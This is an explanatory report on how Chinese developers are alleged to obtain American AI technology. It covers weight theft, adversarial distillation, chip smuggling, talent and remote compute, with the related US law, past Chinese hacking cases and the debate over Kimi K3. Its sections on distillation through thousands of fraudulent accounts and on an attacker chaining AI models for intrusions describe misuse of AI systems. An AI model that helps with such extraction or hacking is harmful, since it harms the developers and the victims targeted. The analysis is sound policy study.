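# Chinese acquisition of American AI technology: model weights, training know-how, chips and talent

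## What can be taken, and when taking it is a crime

American officials and AI companies say that Chinese developers obtain American artificial intelligence by training on the outputs of American models, smuggling restricted chips, recruiting experts and stealing secrets. The Chinese government denies this. Independent analysts disagree about how much of this activity the Chinese state directs and how much Chinese AI has benefited from it. Part of the confusion comes from using "theft" in public debate for acts as different as breaking into a company's network and hiring one of its engineers. Some of these acts are serious federal crimes, some are breaches of contract, and some are legal.

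### The parts of a frontier model

The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. To build one, a developer collects a very large amount of text and other data, and its engineers write a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts that data well. The program runs for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The developer then trains the model further on examples and ratings to make it better at answering questions or writing code. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model.

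Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, divides what a rival might want into the model itself and the three inputs used to build it: algorithms, data and hardware. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member. One can add to her list the people who do the work, since much of what they know isn't written down.

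AI companies generally treat the weights as their most important secret. Toner puts the file for today's leading models at several terabytes, which makes it difficult but possible to get out of a company's network. A thief who managed it would have the model's capabilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training, and could modify the model or build on it. He would still need chips, because the file far exceeds the memory of any single AI chip. Running even one copy takes a group of chips, and serving millions of users takes a great many such groups. The file also contains no record of which data the developer used, in what order, or which experiments failed, so the weights alone would not be enough to produce the model's successor.

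Training know-how consists of the design of the model, the sequence of training steps (the "recipe"), the settings, and many small practical discoveries. Toner calls the private part "algorithmic secrets". Some of these secrets can be stated in a sentence or two, so a thief could copy one from an internal document or a chat channel, and researchers remember them when they change employers. Someone who learns such a secret can skip the experiments that led to it, but still needs data and chips to use it.

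Training data includes trillions of words from the internet and elsewhere, examples that experts have written for particular tasks, and large collections of rankings in which people or AI systems compare answers. Someone who steals it saves the cost of assembling it but still has to train a model. Toner told the senators that in early April 2026 hackers seized four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American developers. She thought much of it was likely to be usable for training advanced models.

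Chips differ from all of these because they are physical objects, which nobody can copy like a file. A developer that wants ten thousand chips has to obtain every one of them, and the chips don't give it the model, the data or the know-how. Chip designs are files, but Toner considers stolen designs of limited use to anyone without access to a leading-edge chip factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs the great majority of those.

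A developer can also use chips it never possesses, through remote computing access. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), describes this as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity there. The developer can run the same calculations as the chips' owner, for as long as that owner and its government allow it.

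Companies can also hire away researchers. An experienced researcher brings judgment about what to try and what to avoid, and can pass it on to new colleagues. The old employer's code, data and chips are supposed to stay behind.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another and usually stronger model, the "teacher". Google researchers introduced the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, training the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible answer. With today's language models, a developer usually sends the teacher many prompts and trains the student on the replies. Companies routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make its small, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academic researchers distil commercial models too, mostly without objection. An outsider needs only an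 ordinary customer's access to the teacher. The student's developer gets useful training data and can shorten or skip some stages of its work, but it does not get the teacher's weights, and Toner stresses that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms of use. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) quotes a joint advisory in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but call its use by Chinese companies against American models "malicious", though others prefer the term "adversarial".

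### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain from practice and that documents do not fully record. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, gave a congressional commission an example from chipmaking. An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, is hard to build even from stolen designs, and keeping it running when things go wrong takes teams of engineers with decades of experience. Training a large model plausibly also depends on tacit knowledge, such as an engineer's ability to tell from an odd-looking graph that a run is about to fail. However, Lohn points out that companies are now writing down more of what their staff know so that AI systems can act on it, and an intruder can copy whatever they write down.

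### Five kinds of conduct

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes economic espionage and trade-secret theft crimes, and both require a trade secret. Information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it has economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Unpublished weights, a private training recipe or a chip design could meet that test, but a published paper could not. In January 2026, the former Google engineer Linwei Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Act.

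Economic espionage carries the heavier penalty. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section, 18 U.S.C. 1831, prosecutors must prove that the defendant

- knowingly stole a trade secret, copied or passed it on without authorisation, or received it knowing that someone had stolen it, and
- intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government, a foreign instrumentality or a foreign agent.

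An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million for economic espionage. For Chinese companies, the important term is "instrumentality". The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, repeats the statutory definition, which covers any organisation or firm that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A state laboratory should easily qualify. For a private company, prosecutors have to show a substantial connection to the government, not just that the company is Chinese.

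Trade-secret theft, 18 U.S.C. 1832, covers the same acts of stealing, copying and receiving, but the surrounding elements differ. According to the Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)*, the jury must find that

- the defendant intended to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner,
- the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or one intended for it,
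- the defendant intended or knew that the owner would suffer injury, and
- he acted knowingly.

No foreign government appears in that list. The beneficiary can be a competitor, a friend or the thief himself. The maximum prison term is 10 years.

Suppose an engineer in California copies his employer's training code and takes it to a start-up he founded in Shanghai. Section 1832 applies if he hoped to profit and knew the theft would harm his employer. A conviction under section 1831 would require further proof, for example that the start-up is an instrumentality of the Chinese government or that he intended the code for a ministry. The benefit to the government need not be financial. A reputational, strategic or tactical benefit is enough, even if the government never receives it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

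It is not entirely clear how much the foreign government itself must have done for section 1831 to apply. The statute's elements concern what the defendant intended or knew, and none requires that Beijing asked for the secret or paid for it. Yet the Ninth Circuit's commentary, quoting earlier decisions, reserves the jury instruction for cases with evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity", and an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, *1133. 18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, also refers to a need for foreign government activity. A guilty verdict under section 1831 therefore establishes who the defendant meant, or knew, would benefit, but does not by itself establish that the Chinese state directed him. A verdict under section 1832 does not rule out a state role, because the prosecution did not need to prove one.

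Both sections also punish attempts and conspiracies. For those charges, the information need not have been a real trade secret, as long as the defendant reasonably believed it was.

An export-control violation is a different sort of offence, because nothing has to be secret or taken without the owner's consent. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The restrictions also apply to companies operating elsewhere if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A trader who pays full price for a server containing these chips in Singapore and ships it to Shenzhen has taken nothing from the manufacturer, but he has committed diversion, which means moving controlled chips to a user or country that the licence or rule does not allow. The Bureau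 of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs these controls.

American AI companies' terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on model outputs. Most unauthorised distillation is a breach of contract under these terms, for which the company can close the customer's account or sue. It is unsettled whether such distillation is also a crime. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that ordinary breaches of terms generally do not violate the federal computer-crime statute, though using false identities might.

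The remaining kind, lawful acquisition, is broad. Anyone may read a published paper or, subject to its licence, download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has put the weights online. Hiring is lawful too, and the Economic Espionage Act does not apply to people who use knowledge and skill they developed lawfully. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department maintains that a departing employee can violate the Act by memorising a trade secret as well as by copying it. The department also warns that such cases are hard to prove without tangible evidence, because the defendant can answer that "great minds think alike".

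Renting computing power once seemed lawful. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly mention rented capacity. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies in the mid-2020s could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them abroad.

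That changed on 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule took effect (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule places duties on both hardware sellers and data centre operators. Smaller rentals don't need a licence unless BIS notifies a party otherwise.

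BIS also maintains that the 2023 rule had already prohibited such arrangements. Before the new rule, according to WilmerHale, the agency had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law to regulate such access. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*.

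The table sets each thing that a developer might want against the people who usually take it and the American law that may apply.

| What changes hands | Who usually does the taking | Which law, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | For secret weights, an outside hacker or an insider; for open weights, anyone with an internet connection | Secret weights: trade-secret theft, or economic espionage if the taker intends or knows that a foreign government will benefit. Open weights: none, beyond the licence |
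| Model outputs | A rival developer using customer accounts | The provider's terms of use; the reach of criminal law is unsettled |
| Training know-how | An employee who copies files, a hacker, or a researcher who changes jobs | Trade-secret theft or economic espionage if it is secret; none for published methods or general skill |
| Chips | Traders and intermediary companies that buy abroad and ship onward | Export controls |
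| Rented computing power | A developer that leases capacity in a foreign data centre | Since November 2026, a licence requirement for suppliers and data centres above the threshold |
| People | Companies, universities and government talent programmes that recruit them | None for the hiring itself; trade-secret law if the recruit brings secrets along |

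## Two decades of technology and data theft before AI

American complaints about Chinese hacking predate the dispute over AI models by roughly twenty years. The earlier cases concern jet engines, nuclear plant designs and personnel files, and the evidence of a Chinese state role varies widely. In some cases investigators only traced an intrusion to computers in China, while in one a jury convicted a Chinese intelligence officer.

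### Titan Rain and Operation Aurora

American investigators gave the name Titan Rain to a series of intrusions into government and contractor networks from about 2003. According to Time's *The Invasion of the Chinese Cyberspies*, the targets included the arms maker Lockheed Martin, the Redstone Arsenal military base, NASA, the World Bank and Sandia National Laboratories, which designs much of the American nuclear arsenal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Titan Rain* also lists the unclassified networks of three US government departments and of the British defence and foreign ministries.

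The intruders collected as many files as they could and sent them to mainland China through computers in South Korea, Hong Kong or Taiwan, usually within half an hour. They took Army flight-planning software and detailed schematics for a NASA Mars probe. None of the files then known to be stolen was classified, but export-control law covered many of them.

Shawn Carpenter, a security analyst at Sandia, traced the intrusions in his own time to three routers in the southern province of Guangdong. That suggested where the hackers were, but not who employed them. Officials at three agencies told Time they did not yet know whether the spying was the work of the Chinese government, a private company or unconnected individuals. *U.S. Government Computers Attacked from China* (Schneier, 2005) quotes a press report saying that some American analysts in the Pentagon were convinced the Chinese government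 was involved, while others suspected hackers from elsewhere were hiding behind Chinese networks. The Chinese government called the accusations "totally groundless" and, according to an American law-enforcement official, did not cooperate with the investigation. Sandia fired Carpenter for using information from his job without permission.

Operation Aurora, in 2009, targeted private technology companies, and Lohn describes it as a theft of intellectual property from American technology giants. Google, the best-known victim, disclosed in January 2010 that an attack originating in China had taken some of its intellectual property, and that the attackers had also tried to read the email of Chinese human-rights activists. A commercial rival would have little use for activists' email, so the attempt was evidence of state involvement, though only circumstantial. Google stopped censoring its Chinese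 search results and moved the service to Hong Kong. The Chinese government denied any part in the attack.

### The five officers of Unit 61398

In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) on 31 counts, including economic espionage and trade-secret theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* called these the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. The alleged victims were the nuclear company Westinghouse, the American subsidiaries of the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, three metals companies (U.S. Steel, Alcoa and Allegheny Technologies) and the steelworkers' union.

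Prosecutors said the officers got into some of these networks by sending employees deceptive emails. According to the indictment, one officer stole from Westinghouse while it was building four power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company over how much technology to transfer. He took specifications for the plants' pipes and pipe supports, and later the emails of the executives responsible for the relationship with that company. The hackers allegedly took production data, cash-flow figures and lawyers' advice on a trade dispute with Chinese manufacturers from SolarWorld, and emails about trade strategy from the union. Much of this information would be useful in a negotiation or a lawsuit but not in manufacturing.

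The alleged link to the state rested on more than the officers' rank. Prosecutors said that their unit, Unit 61398, had assigned one of them to do programming for a state-owned steel company, including work on a secret database of intelligence on American competitors. A later US trade investigation described a similar request from the oil industry. According to *Careful what you wish for*, a commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, the state oil company CNOOC asked Chinese military intelligence in 2012 for information on American oil and gas companies to strengthen its position in negotiations.

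No court has tested the charges against the five officers. WJCT's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don't They Deter Cyberattacks?* reported almost five years later that most defendants in the hacking indictments remained in China and would probably never stand trial. In another case from 2014, prosecutors charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, over the theft of data on Boeing's C-17 transport aircraft and Lockheed's F-22 and F-35 fighters. He pleaded guilty in 2016. John Carlin, then the assistant attorney general for national security, identified Su's partners as hackers from the PLA's air force.

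### Xu Yanjun and GE Aviation

The best-tested evidence of a state role comes from the case of Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Espionage*, from at least 2013 Xu picked out employees of leading aviation companies and had them invited to China, often to speak at a university, with travel costs and a stipend paid. While the MSS took them to dinner, Xu's colleagues hacked or copied the computers left in the guests' hotel rooms.

 

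One such guest in 2017 was an employee of GE Aviation in Cincinnati. Xu wanted technology related to the company's composite fan module for jet engines, which the Justice Department says no other company has been able to duplicate. After the employee returned home, the FBI took over the correspondence with Xu, writing in the employee's name. Xu asked for system specifications and details of the design process. With GE's cooperation, the FBI sent him a two-page document that carried a warning about proprietary information. He then asked for a directory of the files on the employee's work computer and proposed a meeting in Europe. Belgian police arrested him when he arrived on 1 April 2018, carrying cash and photographs of the employee.

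Belgium extradited Xu, and in November 2021 a jury convicted him on all counts. The judge sentenced him to 20 years. The verdict established, on evidence that the defence could challenge, that an MSS officer tried to steal an American company's trade secrets for the benefit of the Chinese state. Every count was for conspiracy or attempt, so the verdict does not show that China obtained the fan module, and the controlled correspondence suggests that this operation failed. The trial also produced evidence of another operation, which combined recruitment with hacking. In 2013 Xu had directed an insider at a French engine manufacturer's Chinese plant to put malware on a visiting colleague's computer, aiming to reach the company's network in France.

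In November 2024 President Joe Biden commuted Xu's sentence to time served, on condition that Xu leave the United States and stay out, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2024). The commutation was part of an exchange for three Americans imprisoned in China, the Washington Examiner reported in *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*.

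### The 2015 undertaking

On 25 September 2015, between the first indictment and Xu's arrest, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an agreement on commercial hacking. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The two sides also set up a twice-yearly dialogue to review how quickly and how well each answered the other's requests for help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

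The promise was narrow. It covered only theft by computer, so inviting an engineer to lecture and then asking him for documents fell outside it. It also excluded spying for national security, which both governments do. The word "knowingly" let a government say that it had not known what its hackers were doing, and the agreement was not legally binding. Xi had used broader language in a speech in Seattle three days earlier, when he said that his government would not engage in commercial theft "in whatever form".

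Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) wrote in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* that China appeared to be accepting, for the first time, the American distinction between spying for security and spying for profit. The distinction doesn't fit naturally into Chinese policy, because China's official concept of national security explicitly includes economic security, as The Strategist points out. It can also be hard to apply. Stolen navigation technology could guide a missile or improve a commercial product, and an investigator who sees only the theft can't tell which use the thief intended.

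*Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, studied 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or supported Chinese interests, and found a marked decline in their successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016. It counted 262 over the period, 182 of them on the networks of American organisations. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the drop at 90 percent in two years, and reported that private security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

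However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. That timing fits the indictment of the five officers better. James Lewis, a Washington specialist in cyber policy, said in November 2015 that the indictments had "an amazing effect in China". The timing also fits changes inside China, where Xi was centralising control of military hacking and punishing officers who used state resources for private business. FireEye attributed the decline to a mixture of these reforms, public exposure and American pressure.

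Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, suggested other explanations. The hackers might have become better at avoiding FireEye's detection or choosier about targets, or the targets might have improved their defences. He also noted that the undertaking concerned theft for commercial advantage. Showing that it had worked would therefore require evidence of whether Chinese companies were benefiting from the hacking, not just a count of break-ins.

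The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative had concluded by March 2018 that China was still hacking American companies for trade secrets, and its November update alleged that the thefts had become more frequent and sophisticated, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. China's commerce ministry had dismissed the investigation as "irresponsible" when it began. The American government's own position was not uniform, and in July 2018 the State Department was still "monitoring" China's adherence to the 2015 agreement on espionage, Mitchell (2018) reported in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*.

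Analysts disagree about whether the theft had resumed or had never really stopped. In *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, Goldsmith and Williams (2018) argue that state-sponsored commercial theft never came close to ceasing, and that the apparent lull had more to do with better concealment and Xi's crackdown on freelance hacking than with his promise. They acknowledge that the later rise in reports might reflect more theft, better American detection or both. They also note that several incidents in the 2017 and 2018 indictments happened after the promise. One of those indictments accused two men of a twelve-year hacking campaign in association with the MSS.

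The Strategist gives more weight to a change in which Chinese agencies did the hacking. In late 2015 the PLA began moving most of its hackers into a new force that concentrated on preparing for war, and the MSS appears to have taken over much of the espionage, with more careful targeting and greater deniability. On this account, American pressure did change Chinese behaviour, but the change left the United States facing a more professional opponent. The same commentary calls the trade investigation's evidence of theft after 2015 "rather limited", because most of its examples, including Westinghouse and SolarWorld, were older.

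These accounts are compatible with both a real fall in intrusions after 2014 and continued theft by fewer or more skilful hackers. The evidence that the promise caused the fall is weak. It is also unclear how many of the intruders Xi could have restrained with an order, since FireEye's 72 groups included contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals as well as government units.

### Personal data, and a foothold in infrastructure

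Some of the largest thefts that Americans attribute to China were of personal data rather than technology. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, disclosed that intruders had taken the records of more than 21 million people, including background checks of applicants for security clearances. The health insurer Anthem lost data on nearly 80 million customers the same year. In 2017 hackers took records on about half of all Americans from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military over the Equifax theft in 2020, but the four will almost certainly never appear in an American court, according to Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers*.

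The Xu case suggests how an intelligence service can use such records. Xu also handled Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, and told him to collect biographical information on people the MSS might recruit. Xu supplied at least nine names, and Ji obtained background reports on them. The OPM files would offer similar material on millions of people, including their relatives, foreign contacts and past employers, and a credit file can show who is short of money. A service could combine the two to decide whom to approach, or to check whether a supposed diplomat is really a spy. Bulk data that contains no technology is therefore still useful for stealing technology later.

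The 2015 undertaking probably did not forbid the OPM theft, because a government's personnel records are an ordinary target for spies. The Equifax theft is harder to classify, because Equifax is a private company whose data has obvious intelligence value. Lohn leaves open whether either theft fell within the limits American officials hoped China would accept.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking operation against American critical infrastructure, had yet another purpose. American agencies believe the hackers wanted a lasting foothold so that China could disrupt services in a crisis or war. The operation is therefore evidence of what Chinese hackers can get into, but not of an effort to acquire technology. Pusztaszeri and Harding's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* also distinguishes espionage from preparing the ground for conflict, and describes China as powerful in both. The Five Eyes (the intelligence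 alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) attributed the operation to the Chinese government in 2023. China rejects the attribution and has published its own reports since 2023 to refute it, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *China's Expanding Cyber Playbook*.

### What stolen technology has been worth

None of these cases shows how much the technology helped whoever took it. A company can steal a design and fail to use it, or use it to build something a year sooner than it would have anyway. The best measurement of this benefit comes from Cold War Germany, where the collapse of the East German state exposed its intelligence service's records.

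In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) linked the information that East German informants in the West supplied about each industrial sector between 1970 and 1989 to that sector's gap in total factor productivity between the two Germanies. Total factor productivity is the output a sector gets from a given amount of labour and capital, a rough measure of its technology and organisation. If espionage helped, the gap should have narrowed more in sectors where informants supplied more information.

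The study estimates that, without industrial espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. In a hypothetical case where East German productivity was 40 percent of the West German level with espionage, it would have been about 35 percent without it. That is a substantial gain, but it would still have left East Germany far behind.

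A relatively small number of high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain. Gains from espionage were also larger in sectors where East Germany was already close to West Germany's technological frontier. One plausible reason is that engineers who nearly understand a technology can use a stolen document that would baffle beginners. If so, a country that neglects its own research would gain less from espionage.

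Theft may also replace research, because engineers have less time to invent when they are copying. The productivity estimate does not settle this, since a country can catch up by copying without getting better at inventing. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes espionage in *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) as a cheaper but riskier alternative to research for countries that struggled to afford it, and one that brought fewer breakthroughs.

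The 13.3 percent figure should not be applied to China. East Germany was a small planned economy with restricted access to Western technology, so espionage supplied a large part of what it could get. China has bought, licensed and copied foreign technology on a huge scale, hired people who know it and built a large research system of its own. In the Westinghouse case, the alleged theft of pipe specifications took place during negotiations over a lawful technology transfer, so it would be very hard to say how much the specifications added. No one outside China has been able to consult the MSS's files the way economists consulted East Germany's.

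The findings about quality and closeness to the frontier are more likely to apply to China, because they don't depend much on a country's size or how it runs its economy. They suggest that the volume of stolen data is a poor guide to its value, and that China, with strong engineers in many fields, could gain more from one good secret than East Germany did. But a Chinese success after a theft would not show that the theft caused it, because the companies best able to use a secret are also the most able to succeed without it.

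### What carries over to AI

The AI cases share several features with the earlier ones. Lawful business again occurs alongside alleged theft, and a Chinese developer may be a customer of the American company that accuses it of copying. Insiders matter as much as hackers, and an invitation to speak or a place in a Chinese talent programme may be a first attempt at recruitment or simply an academic courtesy. Investigators can often trace an operation to China well before they can identify who ordered it. When the accused stay in China, the evidence is usually not tested in court.

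Westinghouse and Lockheed had long experience of guarding secrets, whereas Lohn describes many AI companies as relative upstarts that have rarely faced sophisticated espionage. Their business also depends on giving enormous numbers of customers access to their technology. Selling access to a model is close to letting strangers put millions of questions to the company's design team, which GE did not have to do to sell engines.

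A stolen model could also help the thief steal other things. Lohn told the commission in April 2026 that leading models were beginning to offer a tactical advantage in cybersecurity because they are good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos was not open to the public at the time, so in his view China would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. The companies that run such models also hold lists of thousands of unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to a hacker even without the model.

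Attackers have also begun to use AI in the intrusions. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, each with its own job, and used them against real victims. The techniques were ordinary, but the system could try a great many of them. However, he considered the danger of a large increase in China's hacking capacity "more hypothetical than realized".

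## The case that acquisition drives Chinese AI, and the case that it does not

Chinese companies now build models that come close to the best American ones, and people disagree about how they got there. The dispute sharpened after 16 July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model. K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests of front-end coding (writing the part of a website or app that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce replied by listing front-end coding among the successes of Chinese companies' own research.

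### Copying as the core of Chinese development

The National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA made the strongest official version of the accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. They wrote that Chinese companies' distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*). According to CNN, the agencies think the companies use distillation to save money and get products to market faster.

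Yusuf Mahmood had set out the reasoning in more detail that April, in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026). He directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's AI agenda. He starts from the premise that China doesn't have the chips or the concentration of talent to match the best American developers. He cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google does, and theirs is spread across dozens of companies and universities.

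Mahmood then argues that copying is widespread and getting more sophisticated. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have reported distillation in breach of their terms of use, and Anthropic alone counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In testimony to a House committee on the same day, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), he added that, by OpenAI's account, the copiers now use its models to filter data and simulate feedback from human raters, as well as to collect answers.

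His last premise is that, since early 2025, the best Chinese models have consistently trailed the best American ones by a few months. A developer that waits for an American release, trains on the new model's outputs and then publishes its own model would produce this pattern. Mahmood thinks independent research would be very unlikely to produce it, presumably because discoveries come at irregular intervals. He infers that copying keeps Chinese developers so close, and that without it the American lead "might be far larger than seven months".

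If he is right, distillation cancels much of the advantage that American investment and export controls should give. American companies pay for the research, including failed experiments, and the US government restricts chip sales to make the same research slower and more expensive in China. A developer that can train on an American model's answers avoids some of that expense and delay. The three agencies apply this argument to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025. They say its famous training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

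Mahmood also conceded to the committee that it is "hard to estimate" how much distillation is accelerating Chinese AI, though his argument depends on the size of that effect. An analyst told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that such beliefs increasingly shape American policy towards China "whether fully substantiated or not".

The American companies make the same accusation about their own products. OpenAI told the House committee in February 2026 that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026). Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called adversarial distillation industrial espionage (Shopifreaks, *White House tech policy chief accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026).

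The accusers disagree about how involved the Chinese state is. Mahmood describes a coordinated campaign that the Communist Party's national security apparatus supports and contributes to. The agencies say only that the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop summarizes their position as Beijing tacitly encouraging the practice but not directing it.

Part of Mahmood's evidence for a state role has also weakened since April. He relied on former Google engineer Linwei Ding's conviction for economic espionage, the offence that involves a foreign government. A judge then dismissed those counts and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, AP reported in *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal.

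### What the Chinese government says

China's foreign ministry has kept to general denials. At the ministry's *Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, a reporter asked about the advisory. Spokesperson Mao Ning attributed Chinese AI to self-reliance in science and open cooperation, and told the United States to stop "leveling false allegations".

The commerce ministry made a more detailed argument on 27 July in *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*. It said that Chinese companies release their models at almost the same time as frontier American ones, and that some Chinese models already lead in certain capabilities. It complained that American officials were ignoring both facts. The implied argument is that a company can hardly copy a product released at almost the same time as its own, or take the lead by copying. The ministry credited the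 progress to long-term basic research. In October, after Washington imposed sanctions on five companies connected to Ding, it said that China's achievements had "nothing to do with the so-called stealing of trade secrets", AP reported.

In September the ministry responded to the joint advisory by defending distillation. According to *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and it helps poorer countries share the benefits of AI. The ministry accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect the interests of certain companies and to preserve an American monopoly on computing power and data. It also objected to the terms of use, saying some American AI companies abuse their market position by imposing unfair conditions such as broad geographic restrictions.

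In its translation of the July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. These claims don't strictly contradict each other, since a practice can be common without every company engaging in it. But the ministry would not need to defend distillation if its denial were enough.

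The ministry's September statement also does not rule out that Chinese companies train on Claude's answers. The ministry said that the allegation of "industrial-scale" distillation had no factual or legal basis, and that Washington was smearing a common practice as an attack. The complaint about geographic restrictions suggests that Chinese companies want access to American models, though not necessarily for training. None of these statements explains how any Chinese company trained its model.

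### What independent analysts say

Analysts outside government make a more limited case, which holds even if the ministry's denial is false. They point out that Chinese developers have made technical advances that could not have come from distillation.

K3 is the best current example. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two changes that Moonshot had published shortly before. Kimi Delta Attention reduces the memory and computation that long texts require for attention, the mechanism most language models use to relate each piece of text to everything before it. Attention Residuals lets each layer of the model draw selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all up equally. Moonshot says that these changes, together with better training and data recipes and a design that uses a smaller share of the model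 for each piece of text, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Kimi K3* (2026), also attributes K3's performance to unconventional techniques in its architecture.

Claude's answers don't reveal how its layers connect, so Moonshot couldn't have copied this design by distilling Claude. K3 could still have learned a great deal from Claude's answers, even if its architecture is original. An efficient design makes training cheaper but doesn't supply the training data, and Moonshot did not disclose K3's training data or methods when it announced the model.

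Some researchers also doubted Kratsios's charge because Fable 5 had been public only since 1 July, which left about two weeks to distil it and train a very large model, according to Shopifreaks, citing TechCrunch. (Axios dates Fable's arrival to June, which would allow slightly longer.) The short window is a good reason to doubt that Fable was K3's main teacher. It doesn't rule out a smaller contribution late in training, and it doesn't apply to older American models, which Moonshot could have been querying for a year or more.

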